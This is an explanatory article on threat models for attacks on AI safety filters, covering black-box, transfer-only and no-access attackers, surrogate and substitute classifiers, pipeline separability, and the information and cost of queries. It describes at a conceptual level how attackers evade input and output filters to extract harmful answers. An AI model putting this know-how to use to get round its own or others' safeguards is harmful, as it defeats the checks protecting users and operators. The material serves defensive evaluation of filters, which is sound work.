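# Threat models for attacks on AI safety filters: black-box, transfer-only and no-access attackers

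## What a safety filter does and what a threat model must state

A safety filter is a classifier that scores an AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks any that score above a threshold. Companies that run chatbots use these filters to stop people from obtaining, for example, instructions for making a weapon. They also train the models behind the chatbots to refuse such requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals ("jailbreaks"), and a filter gives the company another way to stop them.

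Filters fail too, and how often depends heavily on the attacker's access. An attacker with a copy of the filter can study it directly. An ordinary customer has to guess how it works from what gets blocked. Some attackers prepare on other models and first encounter the filter when they use the attack. Security researchers call a description of the assumed attacker a threat model. The practice predates chatbots. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the study of attacks on machine-learning classifiers back to work on spam filters in 2004.

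### Two filters and the model between them

An input filter scores the user's request before the AI model receives it. An output filter scores the model's answer before the user receives it. The model and its filters together form a pipeline. Write f(x) for the input filter's score of a request x, g(y) for the output filter's score of an answer y, and s and t for the two thresholds. The pipeline returns the answer only if

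f(x) < s and g(y) < t.

If the request scores too high, the model never runs. If the request passes but the answer scores too high, the user gets a refusal instead. Some pipelines have only one of the two filters.

The input and output filters each catch some attacks that the other would miss. A request can look innocent and still lead to a harmful answer, which only the output filter can stop. A user may also ask for the answer in a disguised form that the output filter would score as harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a pipeline built at the AI company Anthropic. They trained its input filter to block requests for answers disguised in this way.

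Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output filter has to score unfinished text. In the Anthropic pipeline, the filter computes a new score after every token (a word or a piece of one) and cuts the answer off at the first score above the threshold. The second condition therefore applies to the highest score the answer receives at any point, and the user keeps any text shown before the cutoff.

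### Thresholds and false positives

Somebody has to choose s and t. Suppose an input filter gives scores between 0 and 1, and in one day receives 10,000 harmless requests and 100 attacks.

| Threshold | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 800 | 8% |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter blocks. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 25 more attacks and blocks 90 more harmless requests, fewer than four for each attack. Lowering it further to 0.2 stops only 10 more attacks and blocks another 700 harmless requests, or 70 for each attack. At that setting, almost nine in ten blocked requests are harmless, even though the false-positive rate is only 8%, because attacks are rare. Developers face the same trade-off in practice. Sharma and colleagues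 report that their first prototype prioritized robustness and refused far more than later versions did, one of which raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Adding a second filter can block more harmless traffic as well as more attacks. If each of two filters blocks 1% of harmless traffic, together they block between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their errors overlap. Overlap matters even more for attacks. Two filters that each miss 15 attacks in 100 will together miss about two if their errors are independent, but all 15 if they miss the same ones. Independence is an optimistic assumption. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (AI 100-2), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that detection systems may fail in the same places as the models they monitor.

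The catch rate also depends on future attacks resembling today's, an assumption the false-positive rate does not need. At a threshold of 0.5, 15 of the 100 attacks get through. An attacker who finds out which ones will stop sending the other 85, and the catch rate may then fall to nearly nothing while the false-positive rate stays the same. Testing on random inputs gives little warning of this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. A defender can therefore estimate the false-positive rate from ordinary traffic, but a catch rate means little until the defender has specified the attacker.

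### The four parts of a threat model

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and both Carlini and colleagues and Vassilev and colleagues use the same headings. "Capability" has to cover a lot of ground, however. In research on images it mostly means how far the attacker may alter a picture. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023), for instance, sets a maximum distance between the original image and the altered one, and for some attacks also counts the queries that the attacker sends to the model. For a safety filter it helps to split capability in two, since two customers with identical accounts may differ a thousandfold in how much they can send. That gives four parts:

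- the goal, meaning the result that would count as a success for the attacker
- knowledge, meaning what the attacker has learned about the filter: its design, its training data, the rules it enforces
- access, meaning what the attacker can do with the filter itself, from holding its weights (the numbers that training has set) to never reaching it at all
- the budget, above all the query budget, which is the number of inputs the attacker can send before cost, rate limits or detection put an end to it.

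Knowledge of a filter is different from access to it, but the literature often conflates the two by treating "white-box" and "black-box" as levels of knowledge. Sharma and colleagues, for example, published how they trained their filters, including the written rules behind the training data, though they withheld some details for security. A reader of that paper knows a good deal about the filters but can't compute their scores from it.

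Biggio and Roli further divide the attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the classifier uses), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker may know some of these exactly and have only estimates of the rest. They also object to the phrase "zero knowledge", because even an attacker who has seen none of the four knows what task the classifier performs, and so roughly what kind of data its makers trained it on. The objection is fairly strong for safety filters, because their purpose is public and their operators usually publish a policy on what users may not ask for.

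A threat model must state all four parts so that others can test the security claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, such a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. "This filter is robust" is a claim of that kind. A testable claim, invented here as an example, is that a customer with an ordinary account, who has read the public documentation and can send 1,000 requests, will not find a single attack that yields detailed answers to more than one in ten of a fixed list of harmful questions. If a tester working under those conditions finds such an attack in 800 requests, the claim is false. If the tester succeeds only by using a stolen copy of the filter, the defender has learned something useful, but the claim stands because it didn't cover attackers with that access. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who attack published defences to distinguish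 between attacks inside and outside the stated threat model.

A claim that a filter is robust may always need to specify an attacker. In a proof that NIST has publicised, Vassilev argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. But the existence of a successful prompt does not determine how long a particular attacker would need to find it, so the claim should also state the attacker's budget.

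### What the attacker may want

An attacker's most modest goal is to get one harmful answer to one question. This attacker can use the whole budget on that question, and the method doesn't have to work on any other.

A universal attack is one attack that works across many harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on these attacks because they most fear people without expertise who want to carry out a long technical process. Such a person needs help at most of the steps and cannot check whether an answer is right, so a single success is of little use. Whoever finds a universal attack can also easily share it with people who could never have found it.

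The two goals require different ways of counting successes. Suppose a tester has ten harmful questions and ten attacks, and each attack works on only one question, with no two working on the same one. Against an attacker who can choose a different attack for each question, the filter fails on 100% of the questions. As a universal attack, each of the ten has a success rate of 10%. Both figures are correct, but a report that gives one without stating the attacker's goal will mislead some readers.

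Some attackers want the filter to make the opposite error and block harmless users, either to damage the service or to push its operator into switching the filter off. Biggio and Roli class attacks on legitimate users' access as availability violations, and evasion of a detector as an integrity violation. Vassilev and colleagues keep both categories and add a third for generative AI, misuse enablement, which covers attempts to get round the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. Getting a harmful answer past a safety filter is misuse enablement, while making the filter block harmless users fits their general definition of an availability breakdown. The difference matters when the defender sets the filter's threshold, because lowering it makes harmful answers harder to get but false alarms easier to provoke.

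### Why passing the filter is not yet success

An attack can get past a filter without achieving anything. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of filters for language models, count an attack as successful only if the filter allows the exchange and the model's answer is harmful. They state this rule for one filter at a time. In a pipeline with two filters, an attack succeeds only if f(x) < s, g(y) < t, and y gives the attacker the harmful content they wanted.

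The third condition is often the hardest to meet. Changes that lower a request's score can also garble it so that the model misunderstands it. If the model does understand, it may refuse, or it may give only general information found in any encyclopedia, which passes the output filter because it contains nothing to block.

In another invented case, an attacker tries 100 harmful tasks once each. The input filter lets 40 requests through. The model refuses 20 of them and answers the other 20. The output filter blocks 8 answers, and 5 of the 12 that reach the attacker are wrong or too vague to use. The attack passed the input filter in 40% of cases and succeeded in 7%. Wang and colleagues accordingly report the share of attacks that pass the filter separately from the attack success rate, and readers who see a high figure in a paper should check which of the two it is.

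The success rate also depends on how harmfulness is judged. Wang and colleagues include a judge in their definition, a classifier that compares the answer with the attacker's objective. Sharma and colleagues compare the answer's level of detail with that of an answer from a model without filters. A judge that accepts any answer on a forbidden subject will produce a higher success rate than a stricter one on the same transcripts.

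This requirement replaces the limit used in image research, where the attacker may change a picture only slightly, so that it still shows what it showed before. An attacker writing a harmful request is not limited to small changes. Carlini and colleagues give malware as a similar case, in which the attacker may rewrite the program freely as long as it still does its damage.

### Access, surrogates and transfer

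An attacker with white-box access has the filter's weights and can run it privately. They can compute the exact score of any input, and also the gradient, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input. This lets them search methodically for low-scoring inputs without the operator finding out. The weights may have leaked, or the operator may have deployed a filter whose weights are public. Defenders test against white-box access even when they think it unlikely, because it is close to the worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

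Black-box access means that the attacker can send inputs to the filter and see some response, as an ordinary customer can, but cannot see the filter's internals. Responses range in detail from a numerical score to a bare refusal, and in a pipeline the customer may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model. Researchers use "grey-box" for cases between black-box and white-box, such as an attacker who knows a filter's architecture but does not have its weights.

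A surrogate is a model that the attacker uses in place of the target filter, which is the deployed filter the attacker wants to get past. It may be a published filter built for the same purpose or a classifier that the attacker trains. In Biggio and Roli's scheme, an attacker who lacks the target's training data collects similar data and trains a classifier on it. The attacker can label this data by querying the target, if it is accessible, or without using the target at all. Either way, the attacker has white-box access to the surrogate, and experiments on it use none of the query budget and don't appear in the operator's logs.

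An attack developed on a surrogate works against the target filter only if it transfers, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. Transfer is different from universality, which means that an attack works across many requests, and an attack can have either property without the other. Even if an attack transfers to the target filter, it succeeds only if the model behind the filter gives a useful harmful answer. A transfer-only attacker prepares the attack on surrogates and cannot query the target filter beforehand. A no-access attacker can neither query the target filter nor obtain a ready-made model trained for the same task.

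## What black-box access can mean

A customer who types requests into a chatbot and reads the replies has black-box access to its filters. Researchers have also used the term for attackers who know a classifier's architecture, attackers who have data similar to its training data, and attackers who cannot send the target any inputs. Readers of a claim that a filter "resists black-box attacks" therefore still need to find out which kind of attacker the testers meant.

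### One term for several attackers

By 2017, research on image classifiers had already divided "black-box" attackers by whether they could query the target. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) defines two black-box adversaries, both of whom know the target's architecture and training procedure. The interactive adversary can also query the target, while the non-interactive one must train a local model and rely on the attack transferring. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) reserves "black-box" for attackers who can query the target and calls the others "blind". *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) introduces "NoBox" for an attacker without queries. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses "black-box" for a transfer-only attacker, who has full access to surrogate models and sends the target no queries while preparing the attack.

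Researchers also disagree about how much a black-box attacker knows of the defence. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) mentions a competition in which black-box attackers had no access to the model and did not know which defence it used. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, allow the black-box attacker to know the defence but not its exact parameters. A defence could therefore do well in the competition and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

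*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) avoids redefining the terms again by listing what a defender might reveal or keep secret: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the randomness the defence uses, and whether the attacker can send queries and what comes back. It argues that any compelling threat model should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. That is reasonable to ask of anyone who claims to have built a robust defence, but it leaves out attackers who cannot query the target, and a defender may still want to know how much damage they could do.

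### Four dimensions and the effect of downloaded models

The fullest attempt to sort these attackers is *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024). It surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers, published from 2014 to 2023, and groups them along four dimensions according to what each attack assumes about the attacker. Earlier surveys had grouped attacks by method.

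**Query access** is the ability to query the target before sending the final input. Suya and colleagues class an attacker who submits only once as having no interactive access, even if the attacker then learns whether the attack worked, because it is too late to adjust the input. Attackers with interactive access may have a limited or unlimited number of queries.

**Feedback** is the amount of detail in the response. With hard-label feedback, the attacker learns only which class the classifier chose. Top-k feedback adds scores for the few most likely classes, and a complete confidence vector gives a score for every class. Hard-label and full-score attacks both count as black-box, but their success rates can differ greatly. According to Suya and colleagues, the best hard-label attack succeeded about 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with complete scores succeeded almost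 every time within the same limit.

A safety filter with only two classes, harmful and harmless, has no real middle level of access. If the filter gives "harmful" a probability of 0.8, "harmless" must have 0.2, so reporting one score reveals both. The middle level does exist for a filter that sorts text into many categories of harm and reports only the highest-scoring ones.

**Data quality** is the overlap between the attacker's data and the data behind the target, either in the examples or in their labels. An attacker may easily collect the kinds of request that a safety filter's developer would have trained on, without knowing how the developer labeled a borderline chemistry question. Overlap is partial when the developer used some public data. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialized fields, describes a safety classifier trained on several open-source safety datasets and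 further examples.

**Data quantity** has two levels, enough to train a useful surrogate and not enough. Suya and colleagues don't fix the threshold, but suggest that an attacker might set it at the amount needed to train a classifier within some chosen distance of the target's accuracy. For safety filters, the necessary data may be available to download. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) trained several guardrail classifiers, with different architectures, on AEGIS 2.0, a safety dataset compiled by another group.

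Pretrained models complicate the two data dimensions because an attacker who downloads a trained classifier benefits from its developer's data without holding any of it. Suya and colleagues therefore record such an attacker as having no data of their own, and set the quality level by the data used to train the downloaded model. They caution that good pretrained models are plentiful for images but may be scarce in security-critical areas. This caution applies less to safety filters. *ExpGuard* describes a family of released classifiers that includes Meta's open-source Llama Guard.

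Three levels of data quality, two of quantity and four of access (no queries, or queries with one of three kinds of feedback) make 24 combinations. In the survey's table, 12 of these are empty because Suya and colleagues found no published attack that assumes them. The empty cells include all eight in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, since anyone can gather a large amount of roughly similar data from the internet, but few can sample from a company's private training set. The empty cells reflect a lack of published research, so they are not evidence that such attacks would fail.

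### Comparisons under unequal assumptions

Suya and colleagues found that papers proposing a new attack often compare it with older attacks that assume an attacker with different resources. Their main example is ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate models to choose its queries. It was originally reported to need fewer queries than Square Attack, an older method that uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues repeated the comparison and gave every attacker the same four surrogates. They also built a simple variant of Square Attack that first tries inputs that fool the surrogates and makes further queries only where those fail.

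| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack, using the surrogates | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs fewer queries than the original Square Attack. But when Square Attack also uses the surrogates, it needs less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF and succeeds slightly more often. Most of the new method's apparent advantage therefore came from its access to surrogates. Suya and colleagues write that matching the assumptions can "often" overturn claims that a new attack is better, but they demonstrate this for only one claim, in an experiment they call preliminary. How often it would happen with the other attacks they surveyed is unknown.

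Comparisons of transfer attacks can also be unequal in computing time. Researchers usually stop each attack after the same number of optimization steps, often 10 or 40, even though a step of one attack may take far longer than a step of another. When Suya and colleagues ran one fast attack for more steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still finished sooner than a slower attack limited to 40 steps. Athalye and colleagues had objected to such limits in 2018, arguing that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. This matters most to a filter's defender when the attackers are transfer-only, because rate limits don't slow them down.

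Transfer-only attackers cannot tell when to stop optimizing. In the same experiments, the attacks almost always fooled the surrogates within moments, while success against the real target continued to rise long afterwards. In one case, however, success against the target peaked at around ten steps, even though the attack's objective on the surrogate kept improving. Suya and colleagues found no reliable signal on the surrogate that an attacker could use to distinguish these situations.

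All of this comes from work on image classifiers, and Suya and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that rankings of image attacks carry over to other fields. Work on language models has since made the more general point that a verdict depends on the assumed access. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines a defence meant to stop people from training their own model on a company's outputs. Its experiments change only one part of the interface, whether the attacker may write the opening words of the model's answer, and that change reverses the conclusion about whether the defence works. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), on attacks that copy a model through its responses, likewise requires equal restrictions on the attacker's knowledge for any fair comparison.

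The same problem arises when choosing between two safety filters. Suppose that testers who saw only refusals beat filter A on 10% of tasks, and that testers who saw exact scores beat filter B on 15%. Filter B may well be better, since its testers had more information to work with. Nobody can tell until the same testers attack both filters under the same conditions.

### Which parts of a pipeline the attacker can reach

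The survey treats the target as a single classifier. For a pipeline, threat models can also differ in how much the attacker sees of each component. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of "separability".

With separable access, the attacker can run each component alone on any input and see its output. McKenzie and colleagues admit that this assumption is odd if taken literally, because an attacker who can run the unfiltered model has no need to get past the filters. They keep it as a worst case because an attacker may have such access to another pipeline and transfer the attack to the target, and because companies often offer filters as standalone services.

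An attacker with semi-separable access must send every request through the whole pipeline but can tell which component stopped it. The wording of a refusal may reveal the component, since a filter typically returns a fixed message while a model writes a fresh refusal each time. *SelfGrader* (2026), for instance, describes an input filter that returns a predefined message without running the model. Response times may also differ between filter and model refusals. The attacker can still reach the output filter only through answers the model has written.

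Under inseparable access, the attacker sees only what the system as a whole does. McKenzie and colleagues consider this hard to achieve because real systems tend to leak information through side effects such as timing. Whether a defender should try to achieve it depends on how much the defense should rely on secrecy.

In the earlier invented case of 100 harmful tasks, the input filter blocked 60 requests, the model refused 20, the output filter blocked 8 answers, and 12 answers reached the attacker. With inseparable access, the attacker sees 88 failures and 12 answers. With semi-separable access, they can divide the failures by cause into 60, 20 and 8, and so see that the input filter is the main obstacle. With separable access, they could also find out how the model would have answered the 60 blocked requests and whether the output filter would have caught those answers.

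Separability is independent of whether access is black-box or white-box, and the type of access can differ between components. An attacker might have the weights of the input filter but know nothing about the output filter. McKenzie and colleagues note that the number of possible threat models grows combinatorially, and they consider only a few. Their transfer attacker has separable white-box access to a substitute pipeline and inseparable black-box access to the real one, so a complete description has to cover both.

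### When one attacker is at least as strong as another

No defender can test every combination. Fortunately some attackers can do everything that others can, and a result about one then says something about the other. Fix a pipeline, a goal and a way of counting successes. Let S(A) be the set of attacks that attacker A is able to carry out, and let v(a) be the success rate of attack a. The best that A can achieve is

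V(A) = max v(a), over all attacks a in S(A).

If attacker B can do everything that attacker A can, then S(A) is contained in S(B), and V(A) ≤ V(B) because B can always carry out A's best attack. For example, an attacker who receives scores as well as decisions can ignore the scores. An attacker with the filter's weights can run it privately and answer their own queries, provided they also know the threshold.

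A defender can draw two conclusions from the inequality. Any limit on what B can achieve also applies to A, so a filter that withstands the best attack by someone with its weights will also withstand attacks by ordinary customers. And any attack that works for A is also available to B. But the defender can't infer from A's failure that B would also fail.

Researchers who analyse security protocols also define attackers by combining separate capabilities, such as phishing or malware on a device, and ask which attackers a protocol withstands. *Trust a Few* (2026) explains that, in this approach, a security claim that holds against one attacker also holds against every attacker with fewer capabilities.

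Attackers can be compared by strength only when they have the same goal. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) ranks attackers from weakest to strongest on several scales but does not rank their goals. This makes sense because someone who wants one harmful answer is neither stronger nor weaker than someone who wants the filter to block honest users. The comparison also has to account for the query budget. An attacker who gets exact scores for ten queries cannot do everything that an attacker who gets bare refusals for ten thousand queries can do.

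### Attackers who cannot be ranked

The ordering is only partial, because transfer-only and query-only attackers can each carry out attacks that the other cannot. A transfer-only attacker can experiment on surrogates without limit, but learns nothing from the target until the attack is under way. A query-only attacker has no surrogate and no useful data. It can learn from the target directly, but every experiment uses up part of its query budget.

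Whether the transfer-only or the query-only attacker does better depends on the filter. If a developer has lightly adapted a published classifier, the transfer-only attacker may do very well, while the query-only attacker may run out of queries before succeeding. The result could be the opposite for a filter built on private data with no rate limit. A defence can also work against only one of the two attackers. Stricter rate limits, for example, hinder the query-only attacker but don't stop anyone from preparing attacks on surrogate models. Testing a filter against one attacker therefore doesn't bound how well the other could do. This also makes filters hard to rank, just as *Trust a Few* notes that two protocols may be incomparable.

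Such pairs are common. Suppose each level in the survey's scheme includes everything below it, and one attacker counts as at least as strong as another only if they are at least as high in every dimension. The 24 combinations form 276 pairs, and in 120 of them (43%), neither attacker is at least as strong as the other. Adding separability and the query budget would raise the share.

An attacker with both surrogates and queries is at least as strong as one with only surrogates or only queries, and may be much stronger. Suya and colleagues call attacks that use both "hybrid", and the drop from 2,317 queries to 117 suggests how much the combination can help. A defender who is unsure whether to worry about transfer or queries can test against the hybrid attacker, though this may mean defending against an attacker who does not exist.

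### The best attack and the attack that somebody ran

V(A) is the success rate of the best attack available to A. Nobody knows which attack that is, and testers can measure only the attacks they try, so measured success rates can contradict the ordering without disproving it.

Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack for an attacker who sees only the chosen label and its confidence score, and allowed 100,000 queries. The adapted attack clearly beat the best earlier attack designed for that setting, but for most of the range it lost to SignFlip, which uses only the label. An attacker who has the score can also run SignFlip, so having the score cannot make them worse off. The experiment shows that researchers have not yet found a good way to use the score.

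The gap is more dangerous with white-box tests, which defenders tend to trust most. Many white-box attacks follow the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless without removing the inputs that fool the classifier. The attack then fails, and *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* warns that the tester may believe the model is robust when a more sophisticated attacker could still fool it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences that claimed white-box robustness and had been accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on this effect, and attacks designed to work around it broke six of them completely and one partly. One defence had kept the classifier's accuracy at 32.8% under the strongest attack its developers had tried, and the new attack reduced it to zero.

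White-box attackers can do everything black-box attackers can, so Athalye and colleagues treat a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one as a sign that the white-box attack was probably poor. Carlini and colleagues remark that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness. This is true if the system resists every white-box attack, but a test in which some white-box attacks fail establishes much less. Testers can avoid the most obvious contradictions by giving the stronger attacker all the attacks that weaker ones have used. This may take some work because, according to *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), an attacker with a stronger capability will often have to adapt a technique designed for a weaker one.

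### Hard cases

Real situations often fall between the categories. The table classifies five of them by what the attacker can do, and lists the fact that would change each classification.

| Situation | Classification | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator also sells the filter as a moderation service | Black-box access to the filter as a separate component | The service runs a different version, which is then only a surrogate |
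| The filter's weights are public | White-box access to the filter, black-box access to the rest of the pipeline | The operator has retrained the filter, so the public weights belong to a surrogate |
| The filter is private, but a sibling model's weights are public | Transfer-only, with a close surrogate | The attacker can also query the target and so becomes a hybrid attacker |
| The filter runs in a locked device that the attacker owns | Black-box access with no query limit set by the operator | The attacker gets the weights out, which gives white-box access |
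| The attacker gets a single submission | Transfer-only, if the attacker can download or train a surrogate | Several attackers share their results |

An attacker may learn more about a filter by querying a moderation service than by querying a chatbot. McKenzie and colleagues give OpenAI's Moderation API as an example of a classifier that customers can call directly. If an operator used the same classifier as its output filter, an attacker could submit any text to it through the API, whereas the chatbot would let them test only text that the model had written. The service may also return scores where the chatbot returns a refusal. Attackers can also learn about a filter from public documentation. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) studies a commercial guardrail that judges each input by answering a list of questions about it. The vendor recommends a particular list in a public guide, which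 an attacker can read, though an operator who has written different questions is less exposed.

An attacker who has a filter's published weights may still not know the threshold, which the operator chooses. They may know that a request scores 0.3 but not whether that is low enough to pass. This attacker is not strictly stronger than a customer who can query the deployed pipeline, because the customer can find out what it blocks. Most attackers with the weights will also be customers, though, so they can query the pipeline too.

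Siblings arise because developers usually build on existing models. According to *ExpGuard*, the two versions of the safety classifier Aegis-Guard are both adaptations of Llama Guard. If a company adapted Llama Guard in private, attackers would have Llama Guard's weights but not those of the company's filter. Some researchers would call this grey-box access, but that label is too vague for a defender, who needs to know that the attacker has full access to a relative of the filter and perhaps none to the filter itself.

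The locked device is an example from Suya and colleagues, who imagine a model running on the attacker's own hardware in a secure enclave (a protected area of the processor that hides the model's parameters). The attacker can query it as fast as the hardware allows, and the operator may never see the queries. How long the access stays black-box depends on how well the device protects the parameters. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) reports that unprotected models on devices could be converted into a form that allowed white-box attacks, while existing conversion tools failed on models that the researchers had obfuscated. Obfuscation that defeats existing tools is weaker protection than an enclave is meant to provide, because somebody may write a better tool.

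Suya and colleagues illustrate the single-submission case with malware that has to get past a victim's scanner its writer cannot query. A writer who also cannot obtain a ready-made model for the task is a no-access attacker, but may still train a surrogate with enough data. Limiting each person to one submission restricts attackers less than it seems to, because they can work together. *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) defines an operation for merging the threat models of colluding attackers, and here the merged attacker has query access that none of the members had. If a hundred people submit in turn and each tells the next what happened, the group has made 99 queries before its last attempt.

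## What query access gives an attacker and what it costs

Each query to a filter gives an attacker some information and uses up part of the query budget. The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on how detailed the filter's responses are. Whether the attacker can make that many queries depends on what the operator does about blocked requests.

### What one response reveals

Suppose a filter blocks every request that scores 0.5 or more, and an attacker's request scores 0.93. The attacker rewords it and the score falls to 0.88. If the filter reports scores, the attacker learns that the change helped and can build on it. With hard-label feedback, the attacker sees only that both versions were blocked and cannot tell whether the change helped. The result changes only when a rewording brings the score below 0.5.

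A hard label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries a full bit only if the attacker considered both outcomes equally likely beforehand. If p is the chance that a request gets through, the average information in the response, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This equals 1 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.02 when p is 0.002. An attacker who expects a block and gets one learns very little, and would need roughly 50 such responses to learn as much as from one response that was equally likely to be a block or a pass.

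Even at one bit per query, twenty responses are enough to single out one possibility among a million if acceptance and rejection are equally likely each time. To get such balanced responses, the attacker needs inputs close to the filter's threshold. These are easy to find in image research, because the attacker can gradually blend a picture the classifier accepts into one it rejects. Text has no obvious equivalent, since an attacker can't average a harmless sentence with a harmful one. Query counts from image research are therefore a poor guide to the number needed against a text filter.

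A pipeline may also reveal which component stopped a request. The attacker then sees four possible outcomes instead of two: a block by one filter, a block by the other, a refusal by the model, or an answer. This raises the maximum information per query from one bit to two, not counting anything the attacker learns from the text of the answer.

### The price of missing scores

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how much harder an attack becomes as the attacker gets less feedback. They tried to make a standard image classifier assign each picture to a randomly chosen wrong class while changing no pixel by more than 5% of its range.

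| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, an attacker who saw only the top class needed more than 230 times as many queries as one who saw every probability. Most of the extra queries went into estimating the probability the attacker couldn't see. Each estimate took 50 queries, because the researchers added slight random noise to the current picture 50 times and counted how often the classifier still chose the class they wanted. The count can substitute for a probability because a picture that keeps its class under noise is probably well inside that class.

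A hard-label attack can need far fewer than 2.7 million queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, report that the original hard-label attack needed over 100,000 queries and that later methods reduced this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In their own tests, the method that used the fewest queries needed a median of 328. Any wrong class counted as success in those tests, which is an easier goal than reaching a specific class. That easier goal is the relevant one for a two-class filter, because a harmful request has only one wrong class to end up in.

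Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned confidence scores for a varying list of labels. They altered a photograph of skiers so that the service labeled it a dog. The attack worked without a complete list of classes or true probabilities, but one picture is not enough to estimate a success rate.

### Substitutes trained on the target's answers

The attacks above need new queries for every picture. An attacker can instead use queries to train a surrogate, then use it to prepare any number of attacks in private. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) called such a surrogate a "substitute" in *Transferability in Machine Learning* and tested the approach on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

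The attackers started with 100 images of handwritten digits and had the target classifier label them. They trained a substitute model on the labeled images, used it to generate altered versions, and had the target label those too. Each round doubled the number of images, so after three rounds they had 800 images and had made 800 queries. They then altered 10,000 digits to fool the substitute and submitted them to the target. When the substitute was a simple statistical model (logistic regression), the Amazon classifier misread 96.19% of the altered digits and the Google classifier misread 88.94%. Both had misread about 8% of ordinary digits.

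Those percentages are less alarming than they look, because the researchers had trained both targets themselves by uploading a public set of digits to the companies' automated training services. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the Google service was not the one Google had trained on its own large collection of images. According to Amazon's documentation, its service also used logistic regression, so the best substitute was the same type of model as the target. The alterations were also large, at up to 30% of the range from black to white.

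A digit classifier also reveals more information per query than a safety filter. A label with ten possible values carries up to 3.3 bits, so 800 labels carry at most about 2,700 bits, while 800 verdicts of "blocked" or "allowed" carry at most 800 bits. The experiment shows that hard labels can be enough to train a useful substitute, but it does not measure how many queries an attacker would need to imitate a safety filter.

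Papernot and colleagues prepared the altered digits on the substitute, and the attack then transferred to the target, which misread them. It still counts as a query attack because they trained the substitute on the target's labels, which a transfer-only attacker could not have obtained. This matters to an operator because the 800 training queries pass through the operator's own system, where a rate limit can slow them and a monitor may notice them.

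The operator has to act early, because once the substitute is good enough, further attacks need no more training queries. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to prepare 10,000 altered digits, less than a tenth of a query per digit, while the most query-efficient attack by Ilyas and colleagues used thousands per picture. Debenedetti and colleagues add that a substitute's training set must include both inputs that the target rejects and inputs that it accepts. If half of 800 training queries were harmful requests that the filter blocked, the operator would have 400 blocked requests to investigate before the real attack began. Debenedetti and colleagues did not measure how many blocked queries a substitute would require.

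Queries may add little for an attacker who already has good surrogates. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) tested attacks that prepare an image on several surrogates and then refine it by querying the target. Across 17 settings, the refinement brought little or no benefit, contrary to earlier claims. The large savings that Suya and colleagues found with Square Attack are compatible with this result, because they came from adding surrogates to a query attack rather than queries to a transfer attack.

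### Why a blocked query costs more than an accepted one

Researchers usually measure the cost of a query attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues object that this treats a holiday photo and a prohibited image as equally expensive to upload. The platform publishes the first and may suspend the account that sent the second. They call a query "flagged" if the classifier labels it as bad, and propose the measure

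cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts the flagged ones, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flag.

Between 50% and 84% of the existing image attacks' queries were flagged, because these attacks search near the boundary between the two classes and often land on the side that gets flagged. If half the queries are flagged and each response gives the attacker one bit, the attacker learns two bits per flagged query.

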